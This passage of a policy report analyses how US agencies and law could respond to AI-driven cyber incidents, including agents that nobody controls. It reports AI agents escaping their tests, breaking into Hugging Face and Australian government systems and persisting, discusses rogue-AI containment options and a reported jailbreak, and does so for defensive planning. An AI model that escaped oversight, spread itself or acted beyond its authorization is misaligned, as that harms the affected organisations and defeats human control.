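Staff could save time by grouping similar flaws, and AI could write the first assessments. A deeper difficulty is that keeping a flaw secret makes sense only while nobody else finds it. In RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7 percent of a stockpile of zero-days within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, also in 2017, estimated 15 to 20 percent for a different set of flaws. The table shows what these rates imply if they stay constant. The last row is invented to show what could happen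 if many people searched the same software with similar AI models.

| Chance that someone else finds the flaw in a year | Flaws still secret after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 94% | 84% |
| 20% | 80% | 51% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% |

At the highest rate, a yearly review comes too late for half the flaws the government keeps. Today's rate is unknown, but CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, by most assessments, China either has models like Mythos already or will have them in just under a year. An American agency that finds a flaw with such a model should expect Chinese agencies to be able to find it too.

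The government could therefore replace case-by-case review with automatic disclosure for flaws that widely available AI models can find. Before asking to keep a flaw secret, an agency would run these models on the same software. If any of them found the flaw, the agency would have to disclose it at once. The board would then review only flaws that are hard to find, which are also the ones most worth keeping secret. The test would sometimes be wrong, because a model that misses a flaw may find it later with a better prompt. It would still spare the board many cases in which secrecy was unlikely to last.

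Disclosure also has limits. Hackers can use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes, while many vendors take much longer to release a patch. If the government sent thousands of reports to a few volunteers who maintain an open-source project, they could miss the urgent ones.

### A clearinghouse under the Treasury

The clearinghouse in the June executive order is supposed to help with that flood. It opened as Gold Eagle in mid-July, about two weeks after the order's deadline. The White House (2026) said the clearinghouse would rely on existing federal authorities and resources. The Treasury houses it, with support from CISA, Homeland Security and the Pentagon, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

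In mid-August, CISA and the Treasury released software that checks incoming vulnerability reports and removes duplicates. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, reports that meet the usual conditions for disclosure then become cases in VINCE, an existing system. The CERT Coordination Center, which the Pentagon funded after the Morris worm in 1988, uses VINCE to connect people who find flaws with those who can fix them.

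A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported that security experts had serious doubts. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, thought a well-run clearinghouse could turn a mass of AI-generated reports into something useful. But she said the CERT centre lacked the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. She also warned that a central store of unfixed flaws would be a "juicy target" for hackers.

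Several experts objected to putting the Treasury in charge. The department had a reason to be involved, because big banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, but it had little experience of coordinating repairs. Alex Stamos, security chief at Corridor, said that Congress had given CISA the job of warning people about flaws and that the government should rebuild the agency. He also thought private companies were handling the problem well. Some of the critics have a commercial interest in that view. Dan Lorenc, for example, doubted that people who find flaws would report to Gold Eagle first, and his company, Chainguard, launched a rival scheme called Athena. His doubt is still reasonable, because a researcher can usually get a flaw repaired fastest by telling whoever maintains the software.

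The experts were most hopeful about using the NSA's knowledge of attackers to help defenders, which only a government can do well. Intelligence agencies know which industries foreign hackers are targeting, so the clearinghouse could tell a water utility which of its hundred missing patches to install first.

The NSA's role in the clearinghouse also creates a risk. The published June order requires the Treasury to consult the NSA when forming the clearinghouse, but it does not mention the equities process or forbid the NSA from exploiting reported flaws before vendors fix them. Unpublished documents may contain such a rule. But without a public one, companies have a reason to withhold their most serious discoveries from Gold Eagle, even if the NSA never misuses a report.

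In the summer, the administration did not name the participating companies, though Cybersecurity Dive noted that Anthropic had said it would take part. The administration does not seem to have published how many flaws the clearinghouse has handled since then, or how quickly vendors fixed them. Gold Eagle was meant partly to coordinate the release of patches, but the outages that patches caused this autumn suggest it was not yet doing this well.

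### The request to pause cryptography research

The NSA protects American communications and reads foreign ones, so a weakness in widely used encryption is both a danger and an opportunity for it. VandeHei reports that in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

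In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency wanted any further work "tightly restricted" to a small team coordinating closely with it, according to Bitcoin Magazine's summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research*. The NSA had also been running its own AI tests of encryption standards for months and keeping the results secret. VandeHei says it is unclear whether all the companies paused.

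The public heard mixed messages on 2 December. The NSA called for organisations to replace vulnerable encryption immediately, but it also issued a calmer statement with CISA and the White House cyber office, which said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the danger was, and that the price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, plunged.

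In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. They had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government about what to disclose and when. They announced no pause, but said that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act and that they would move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027.

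A pause could serve defence, as VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. It could also serve attack, since a weakness that only the NSA understood would let the agency read other countries' messages. The NSA's history gives outsiders reason to believe either explanation. In the 1970s it secretly helped strengthen DES, a public encryption standard, against a method of attack that academics had not yet discovered, but it also favoured a key short enough for a powerful opponent to guess. In 2014 the government's standards institute withdrew a random-number generator that cryptographers suspected the NSA of designing with a back door.

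The public warning is good evidence that defence was a large part of the motive. The NSA issued it sooner than even the companies expected, and the weaknesses will lose most of their value to spies as organisations change their encryption. They will keep some value, because an agency could still use them to read encrypted messages it has recorded over the years.

Whatever the motive, the equities process was poorly suited to this decision. It is meant for cases in which the government has found a flaw and a vendor can patch it. Here private companies made the discovery, and the repair means replacing encryption on millions of systems over several years. The government also cannot fully control whether the discovery stays secret. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer whom the companies cite, argued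 for careful disclosure without slowing research, because no one can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

CISA joined the public statement, but there is no sign that it had a say in the request for a pause. It should have, because it has to help hospitals and utilities with the replacement and could have told the NSA how much time those organisations needed.

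### Separating, merging or mixing the agencies

#### Separate leaders for the NSA and Cyber Command

Critics of the dual hat argue that the NSA and Cyber Command are too large for one officer to lead, and that a spy agency and a military command need different judgement. When the NSA wants to keep watching a foreign network and Cyber Command wants to disable it, the same person represents both sides and decides between them. In 2013, a panel that President Obama appointed after Edward Snowden's leaks recommended separate leaders, but Obama kept the arrangement.

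Defenders of the arrangement reply that one leader can settle such a dispute in minutes. Cyber Command also relies on the NSA's experts, equipment and existing access to foreign networks. In 2016 Congress barred the Pentagon from ending the arrangement until Pentagon leaders certify that doing so would not pose unacceptable risks to Cyber Command's effectiveness. In 2022 a review led by Joseph Dunford, a retired general, reportedly favoured keeping it.

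The debate over whether the NSA and Cyber Command should have separate leaders matters less for AI-driven incidents than it seems. Separate leaders would make the conflict between spying and attacking more visible, but CISA would still have no part in the decisions. The NSA would still both look for flaws to exploit and help fix them.

Taking defensive work away from the NSA would address that conflict more directly. Obama's panel suggested this too, but in 2016 the NSA did the opposite and merged its defensive and spying directorates. Three years later it created a new Cybersecurity Directorate, partly to make its defensive work more visible to the public and companies. The reversal suggests that defence needs its own leaders and name even within a single agency. Companies would trust an entirely separate defensive agency more, but it could lose touch with the people who know how attackers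 work.

#### Giving the NSA the main role at home

The opposite reform would put the NSA in charge of domestic defence. The NSA has the technical staff, it already decides which AI models count as dangerous under the June order, and the leading developers confide in it. This reform would avoid having to build equal skill at CISA, which would take years.

The drawback of a joint agency is that it would spy on foreigners in secret while also working inside American companies' networks. Even with strict rules, outsiders could hardly check that it kept the two jobs apart. Some companies, especially those with many foreign customers, would stop voluntarily reporting flaws and intrusions. A joint agency would also help little in a case like Hugging Face, because the missing evidence was at a developer that the FBI could already have questioned.

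#### Joint teams

A joint team would put the agencies' people in the same room without changing their powers, so that handing over a case would take minutes. Suppose an AI agent nobody controls moves from a server in Germany to one in Ohio. An NSA analyst sees the agent's activity in Germany and gives the team the address of the Ohio server without saying how the NSA learned it. The FBI member asks the hosting company to preserve its records and applies for a warrant. The CISA member warns other companies that rent machines from the same host, and a Cyber Command officer works out what the military could do if the agent moves abroad again.

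This would do the most to reduce the legal and information barriers. It would need enough people with security clearances, and an agreement that defenders get technical details such as addresses unless someone can justify withholding them within about an hour. The team would also need a limit on how long it may watch an intruder before expelling it. Given how fast the agents moved through Hugging Face, a limit of a few hours would be safer than a day. Senior officials could extend it.

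Joint teams are weakest on status and incentives. Members depend on their home agencies for promotion, so an NSA analyst who spends two years helping water companies might be passed over in favour of colleagues who spent that time breaking into foreign ministries' networks. The NSA could require such a posting for senior jobs. CISA has many vacancies, so it would also struggle to send good people without weakening its own work.

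For most AI-driven incidents, joint teams still look like the best of the three reforms, because a president could create them quickly and Congress would not have to give the NSA access to domestic networks. The president would need a separate order to settle how the government may use the flaws that the teams or the clearinghouse collect. That order could allow the NSA and Cyber Command to use reports to Gold Eagle only for defence. Inspectors with access to both organisations' records could then compare the reported flaws with those used in operations, and publish the number of violations without naming the targets.

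## Using military cyber force when no state is behind the attack

A Cyber Command officer on a joint team would have to work out what the military could do about an AI agent running on a foreign server. American doctrine, the written principles on how the armed forces should fight, gives that officer little help if no government sent the agent. It was written for opponents who want something and will hold back if the consequences for them become too severe.

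### What the doctrine assumes

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack, by threatening punishment or by making success look unlikely. American policy applies it mostly to governments. In a defence bill for fiscal 2018, the U.S. Congress called for deterrence plans "focused on key leadership" of Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. A year later, the U.S. Congress (2018) listed finding zero-days and placing malware in advance among the ways to prepare to impose consequences on the same four states. Such preparations are specific to their targets, so malware hidden in an Iranian ministry would be useless against an AI agent on a rented server in Brazil.

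Threats of retaliation did not stop foreign governments' hackers, who rarely did enough damage at once to provoke it. In 2018 the United States therefore adopted a strategy of "persistent engagement", as Just Security's *The Defense Department's Measured Take on International Law in Cyberspace* (2020) recounts. Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, two of its main theorists, argue that Cyber Command should constantly contest an opponent's operations, so the opponent spends time and money on repairs and gradually learns which targets to leave alone. The Pentagon's related idea, "defend forward", means disrupting an attack at its source, usually in foreign networks, before it reaches American ones. Around the 2018 midterm elections, Cyber Command cut off internet access at a Russian troll farm.

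These ideas apply fairly well to criminals. In 2020 Cyber Command reportedly sent false instructions to computers infected with TrickBot, malware used by ransomware gangs, to cut the computers off from the TrickBot operators' servers. The operators soon recovered. A year later, Cyber Command and a foreign partner reportedly diverted traffic from the website of another gang, REvil. One of REvil's leaders announced that somebody was looking for him, and the gang went offline. A criminal with AI agents would have the same reasons to fear arrest, but his agents could rebuild a lost server in minutes, so it would be harder to wear him down by attacking his servers than to frighten him.

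The doctrine is of almost no use after an intrusion that nobody ordered. OpenAI did not need deterring from an attack it had not ordered, and defending forward would have meant soldiers breaking into an American company's servers when the government could have phoned the company. The same mistake would be more dangerous with a foreign developer. If agents escaped from a Chinese laboratory's test and Cyber Command disabled the laboratory's data centre, China could reasonably see this as an unprovoked attack. The operation might also lock out the engineers best able to stop the agents.

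It is less clear whether anyone could deter agents that nobody controls. They have no leaders to threaten, but a sufficiently capable agent might weigh its chances of success before acting. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that robust infrastructure and credible containment plans would make an AI system less certain that it could take control. Creating that doubt would be a form of deterrence. OpenAI's agents are a discouraging precedent because they kept trying on their tests despite poor odds.

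Such agents also would not get tired or run short of staff. They would still need computers, so responders could wear them down by cleaning machines faster than the agents took over new ones. This would differ from persistent engagement because no opponent would learn to show restraint. Defending forward is the most useful of the three ideas here, since a harmful program always runs on some computer. But the source might be a thousand hijacked machines, many of them in hospitals and small businesses.

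### What American law permits

Congress has mostly extended Cyber Command's powers one kind of opponent at a time. The main statute is section 394 of Title 10, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, and its official text in the U.S. Code also includes two later laws that build on it. Section 1642 of the *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018) separately authorizes operations against four named states. The table compares these laws with the August 2026 memorandum on foreign cybercriminals, which applies to law enforcement, not the military.

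| Authority | Opponent | Where the government may act | Would it cover agents nobody controls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 394 (2015, widened in 2018) | Threats to the United States and its allies, "including" a foreign power's malicious cyber activity | No limit stated | Arguably |
| Section 1642 (2018) | Russia, China, North Korea and Iran, during an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" | "Foreign cyberspace" | No |
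| Section 1511 of the fiscal 2023 defence act | Any foreign power, during a similar campaign against the government or critical infrastructure | "Foreign cyberspace" | No |
| Section 1505 of the fiscal 2024 defence act | Mexican criminal organisations engaged in smuggling and other crime across the border | No limit stated; consultation with Mexico "as appropriate" | No |
| August 2026 memorandum | Foreign criminal groups | Foreign systems; contractors must stop if they unintentionally target one in the United States | Doubtful |

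The best argument for using Cyber Command against an agent with no sponsor is that the word "including" in section 394 makes foreign powers just one example of what the military may respond to. Until 2018, the section covered only responses to a "foreign power", which mainly means foreign governments, organisations they control, foreign political organisations and international terrorist groups. Congress then rewrote it to cover operations "to defend the United States and its allies, including in response to" a foreign power's activity.

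Congress's separate law on Mexican smugglers could suggest that section 394 does not already cover everyone, although Congress sometimes passes an overlapping law to make a president act. The negotiators who agreed on section 1642 complained of the executive branch's "passivity" towards Russia, so they wanted to push the president to act at least as much as they wanted to give him permission. Section 394 also applies only to operations that somebody has "appropriately authorized". In an emergency, a president would probably rely on it together with his constitutional power to defend the country.

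The August memorandum could tempt officials to mislabel an AI agent as the work of a foreign criminal group when they cannot identify its operator. Under the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), they must assume that a foreign group is not part of a government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise, so they could then start an operation without settling who was behind the agent. The programme's directors still cannot approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force. The programme's capacity may also be small, because companies able to act at scale may not join. Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department official, argues in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble* (2026) that their executives are unlikely to accept its ill-defined legal risks.

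#### NSPM-13

Officials need a procedure for approving an operation even when a statute makes it lawful. President Trump's classified 2018 memorandum, NSPM-13, allows the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defence secretary for urgent operations, according to CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon*. Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, had complained that the earlier approval process was "frozen solid". MeriTalk reported that Congress did not see the memorandum for more than a year.

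The State Department objected that the Pentagon could act without properly considering diplomacy or harm to private companies' equipment. Under the revision that President Biden was about to review in November 2022, the Pentagon would have to send its plans to the White House well in advance, and other agencies could formally dispute them. DiMolfetta reported a review of the memorandum, but that review does not seem to have led to a replacement.

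Because the text is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a delegation could cover an agent with no known sponsor. The phrase "well-defined" suggests that the president has to describe the target or mission beforehand. If so, the procedure is fast against opponents that planners have already considered, but action against an unfamiliar agent would probably need new approval from the White House.

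### Servers at home and in allied countries

If the agent runs on a rented server in the United States, the military cannot act under section 1642, and the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally bars soldiers from enforcing domestic law. The FBI can act instead. Since 2016, a federal judge has been able to issue one warrant for remote searches of hacked computers in five or more judicial districts. In 2021 the FBI used a warrant to delete back doors that hackers had left on hundreds of Microsoft email servers, often before the owners knew about them. In 2023 it took over a network of some 700,000 computers infected with Qakbot, about 200,000 of them in the United States, and sent them a program to uninstall the malware.

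These operations removed harmful software without waiting for an arrest, and responders would need to do the same against an agent nobody controls. But the rule that lets one warrant cover computers in several districts applies to investigations of criminal damage under the hacking law. A judge could reasonably find probable cause at first, but the FBI would have more trouble renewing the warrant after learning that no person had intended the break-in, even if the agent was still spreading. Congress could fix this by authorizing a court order based on the danger from the software rather than on a suspected crime.

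When the servers are in an allied country, the simplest approach is to ask that country for help. In January 2021, police forces from Europe and North America took control of the servers behind Emotet, another malware network, and three months later they removed the malware from infected machines. Planning the operation took far longer than an attack by fast-moving agents would allow. But a local police force that already knew whom to call could have one server switched off in hours.

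Entering servers in other countries without asking them has caused trouble even against an enemy everyone opposed. When Cyber Command attacked the Islamic State's online propaganda in 2016, American officials argued over whether to warn the countries whose servers it would enter. CyberScoop reports that the original NSPM-13 largely prevented the State Department from telling such countries, and that this slowed operations. Allies could avoid this argument by agreeing in advance which machines they would disable for one another, and how quickly.

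### Three justifications in international law

A government that enters a foreign server without permission needs a legal justification if the host country objects. Lawyers look to two documents for this. The first is the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body, completed in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as binding customary law. The second, the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), applies such rules to cyber operations. Independent experts wrote it at the invitation of a NATO-affiliated centre, so it does not bind governments.

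Governments disagree about whether they need a legal justification to enter foreign networks without consent. The Pentagon's general counsel argued in *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations* (Ney, 2020) that state practice was too inconsistent to show a general ban. France holds that a state that penetrates French systems may violate French sovereignty. The United States could therefore consider it lawful to delete a program from a server in Paris while France considered it unlawful.

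#### Self-defence

Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a state may use force in self-defence against an "armed attack". Most of the Tallinn Manual experts judged a cyber operation by its scale and effects, and thought the attacker's intention irrelevant. On that reading, an accident that killed hundreds of people could count as an armed attack. The International Court of Justice, by contrast, has asked whether an attack was meant to harm the state that claimed self-defence.

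Self-defence still requires that someone carried out the attack. In 2004 the International Court of Justice described self-defence as a right against attacks by states. The United States and a majority of the Tallinn Manual's experts think that armed groups can also carry out armed attacks, as al-Qaeda did in 2001. Even that view assumes people acting together. Extending the right to cover a program with nobody behind it would be a new step, and the country hosting the program's server would have done nothing wrong.

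#### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that a state takes to make another state stop breaking an international obligation. If one government disrupted a foreign power grid, the victim state might disable the computers used in the attack. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility allow countermeasures only against a responsible state, so they don't justify one against an AI agent that no state sent. A private company's conduct normally counts as a state's only if the state directed or controlled it, or later adopted it as its own.

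This rule could protect the United States as well as constrain it. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) notes that agents with no instruction to attack anything broke into Australian government computers in 2026. If an American developer's agents did this without the US government's involvement, Australia could not take countermeasures against the United States just because the company was American.

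Australia would have a stronger argument if Washington had known about the agents and refused to stop them. Many governments accept that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another country's rights. The Tallinn Manual includes this duty of "due diligence", but the United States has not accepted it as a general binding rule for cyberspace. Governments also disagree about whether they must warn the responsible state before taking a countermeasure, since a warning could give it time to prepare.

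#### Necessity

Necessity is a much better fit for an agent that nobody controls, because it depends on the danger and not on who caused it. Under Article 25, a state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and if doing so does not seriously harm another state's essential interests.

The Commission's commentary gives the example of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. After salvage failed, Britain bombed the wreck, which lay outside British waters, to burn the remaining oil. No country protested. The ship's owners had not attacked anyone, and Britain did not have to show that Liberia had done anything wrong.

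An agent shutting down a power grid could create a similar emergency, but the theft of five datasets from Hugging Face would not. The "only way" condition is also hard to meet, because a government could not rely on necessity if it could have asked the server's hosting company to switch it off. Germany and the Netherlands have accepted that necessity can apply in cyberspace, and Japan has cited it in connection with its law on disabling attack servers. The Tallinn experts could not agree whether necessity can ever justify force.

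A state also cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the danger. A private developer's mistake alone would probably not count as a contribution by the state. But if American officials had tested a model, learned that it tended to escape and done nothing, a foreign government could argue that the United States had helped create the emergency. Even if the plea succeeds, the state may still owe compensation. It could offer this in advance to make a host country less likely to object.

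### Last-resort options against a rogue AI

These legal conditions would be hardest to meet if an AI had already spread around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice in that case. Vermeer assumes the AI is an imminent, catastrophic threat to humanity and to the survival of the American government.

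His most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics the AI depends on. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Even then, many of the targeted machines might survive, because a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside. The pulses could also wreck the power grids people need to fight back, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

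Shutting down the internet would aim to stop copies of the AI from spreading and coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- **Routing:** The largest network operators could stop announcing the routes that carry traffic between networks. The United States would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably abroad.
- **Domain names:** Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine are based in the United States and the others in allied countries, so this may be the most practical route. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI could store the numerical addresses and manage without names.
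- **Physical connections:** Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables could disrupt most traffic. More than 1,000 exchange points and many private links would remain, so traffic would slow down but not stop.

All three would disrupt banking, public safety and other services, and none would remove the AI. People would then have to hunt it down without the internet.

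Vermeer's third option is to use other AI programs against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power it needed, while "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete its copies. He thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other options, and governments could give them whole data centres to run on, but they are still speculative. Strict controls might leave a hunter too weak to defeat the rogue AI, and with loose controls the hunter could become a second AI that nobody controlled.

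The US Army is already seeking agents with some of a hunter's abilities. According to Help Net Security, documents for a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE describe agents that find targets, copy themselves to nearby devices and then erase themselves. The agents "must operate with minimal human oversight" and report back as little as possible. Nobody outside the programme knows whether a working version exists. In October Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said that a human was still involved in all its agents' work, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). If an ECHOTRIBBLE agent went wrong, the Army would find it hard to notice because the agent would report so little. A foreign government that found the agent might also mistake it for one that nobody controlled.

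Vermeer's pessimism applies to an extreme case. He deliberately leaves out local measures and suggests that, when responders can identify specific targets, cutting power to a group of data centres would probably be better than a nuclear electromagnetic pulse. Such a pulse would almost certainly also fail the test for necessity, because it would devastate countries that had done nothing wrong.

### Cutting off computing power and accounts

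Police, hosting companies and developers can do much of this work without the military. Developers can close an agent's account or stop a test. Hosting companies can switch off rented machines, and police can seize or clean hijacked ones. Gruetzemacher proposes cutting off computers, networks and power in stages, starting by isolating particular systems. For accidents, he favours automatic cut-offs similar to trading halts on a stock exchange.

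The response to the Conficker worm shows that civilians can disrupt an attack without knowing who is responsible. Conficker infected millions of computers from late 2008, and a later version could look for instructions at any of 50,000 new web addresses a day. Microsoft, security researchers and the organisations that manage internet addresses worked together to block or register these addresses before the worm's makers could use them. This largely stopped the makers from sending instructions, but many computers stayed infected for years. Failing to remove AI agents would be more serious, because they might not need further instructions.

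Even military commanders often put defence first. In August 2026 Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley, the Air Force's cyber commander, warned that AI was giving non-state actors advanced hacking abilities. According to ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Cyber Reveals Plan to Fight Hastening Cyberattacks*, he planned to respond mainly by monitoring and hardening his own networks.

Civilian authorities have less power over an agent running on a downloadable model, because it doesn't need an account that the model's developer could close. They also depend on cooperation from companies and governments abroad. If a hosting company ignored a request and its government refused to help, Cyber Command might be the only organisation able to disable the agent's server. Gruetzemacher warns that agents could leave dormant copies elsewhere, so one successful strike might not be enough.

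A president could prepare for this narrow set of cases with a standing order allowing Cyber Command to disable a harmful program on an identified foreign machine once the hosting company and the host government had refused to act or failed to answer within a few hours. The program's damage would have to threaten lives or essential services, and officers would first have to check whether a hospital or another bystander relied on the machine. American diplomats would tell the host government as soon as the operation began and offer to pay for any damage it caused. If the evidence pointed to a foreign government, the order would no longer apply, and the decision would return to the president.

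## Restricting the AI model or its developer

Disabling a server stops one copy of a program. If the danger is that a model is too good at breaking into computers, or that its developer is testing it carelessly, the government has to act on the company that controls it. No federal law gives officials general power to make a developer withdraw a model or stop a test. In 2026 the administration therefore relied on companies' cooperation and on laws Congress had written for other purposes.

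### Export controls

When the Commerce Department can't wait for a new export regulation, it can send a company a confidential "is informed" letter to notify it that a particular export now requires a licence. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

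On the evening of Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received notice that it would need a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos that Anthropic had released to the public with safeguards against hacking. The company had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

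The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a serious one in Fable, and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix any flaws in it. It adds that the flaws Fable found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Commerce does not seem to have published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who was right.

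Commerce cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never before used these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner, including citizens of friendly countries such as Canada.

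Lawyers also questioned whether using a model is an export. Fable's users receive answers but not the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. Commerce had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked that power.

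Commerce could reply that access gives away some of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can train its own model on the answers to huge numbers of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. The rules don't treat giving finished software to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, even though engineers can partly reconstruct the source code from it. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, however, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) called the legal framework at least plausible. For example, an answer that helps someone build a hacking tool might itself count as controlled technology, though that better supports blocking dangerous answers than banning all foreign use.

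Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs programmers in Canada, sued on 23 June. Three days later Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, and Legion dropped its suit, as Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. No court settled whether the government's legal theory was valid, so the government could use it again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Frenkel and Swanson in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*.

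Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the two models, work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and report malicious activity. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed ten days before the letter, had left such cooperation voluntary, but Commerce obtained much of it by pressuring Anthropic.

### The supply-chain-risk label

In 2010 Congress, concerned that hostile suppliers could sabotage the Pentagon's computers, passed what is now section 3252 of Title 10. The law lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems as a "supply chain risk" if an adversary might use its products to sabotage or subvert those systems. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth applied the label to Anthropic in March 2026, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

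The administration went much further than section 3252 allows. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The statute doesn't cover other agencies or contractors' unrelated work.

Agencies obeyed within days, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Homeland Security's leaders ordered Anthropic's tools blocked for all department users, including CISA's staff. Several Commerce offices removed the tools. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on 2 March that his department was dropping the company, and by spring he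 was pressing for a faster response to Mythos.

A judge suspended these measures on 26 March, 12 days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the ban no longer applied to civilian agencies when they wanted the model. However, they had just spent weeks removing the company's products.

Two courts then reached opposite conclusions about two versions of the label. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the section 3252 designation was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government no longer argued that Anthropic could tamper with Claude once it was running on military systems. Lin also noted that, days before the ban, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act on Anthropic, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security.

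But Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under the more broadly worded Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority read the Act to cover a supplier that could manipulate its product, even without malice. Anthropic could train its model to refuse certain tasks. Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the Act covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

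Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The court does not seem to have decided yet.

Even if the government wins, the label would do little against a dangerous model because it only controls what the government and its contractors buy. The developer could keep testing the model and selling it to everyone else, while the agencies defending against it might not have access to it.

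### Consumer-protection law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which Congress passed in 1938 with false advertising among its main targets. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios.

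To prove deception, the FTC would have to show that a company misled its customers, for instance by overstating its safeguards. To prove unfairness, it would have to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by any benefit. Hugging Face could hardly have avoided OpenAI's agents, but it was not OpenAI's customer in the tests that went wrong, and the theft of five datasets may not be a substantial injury to consumers. The companies could also argue that Congress never meant the law to cover how developers test AI models.

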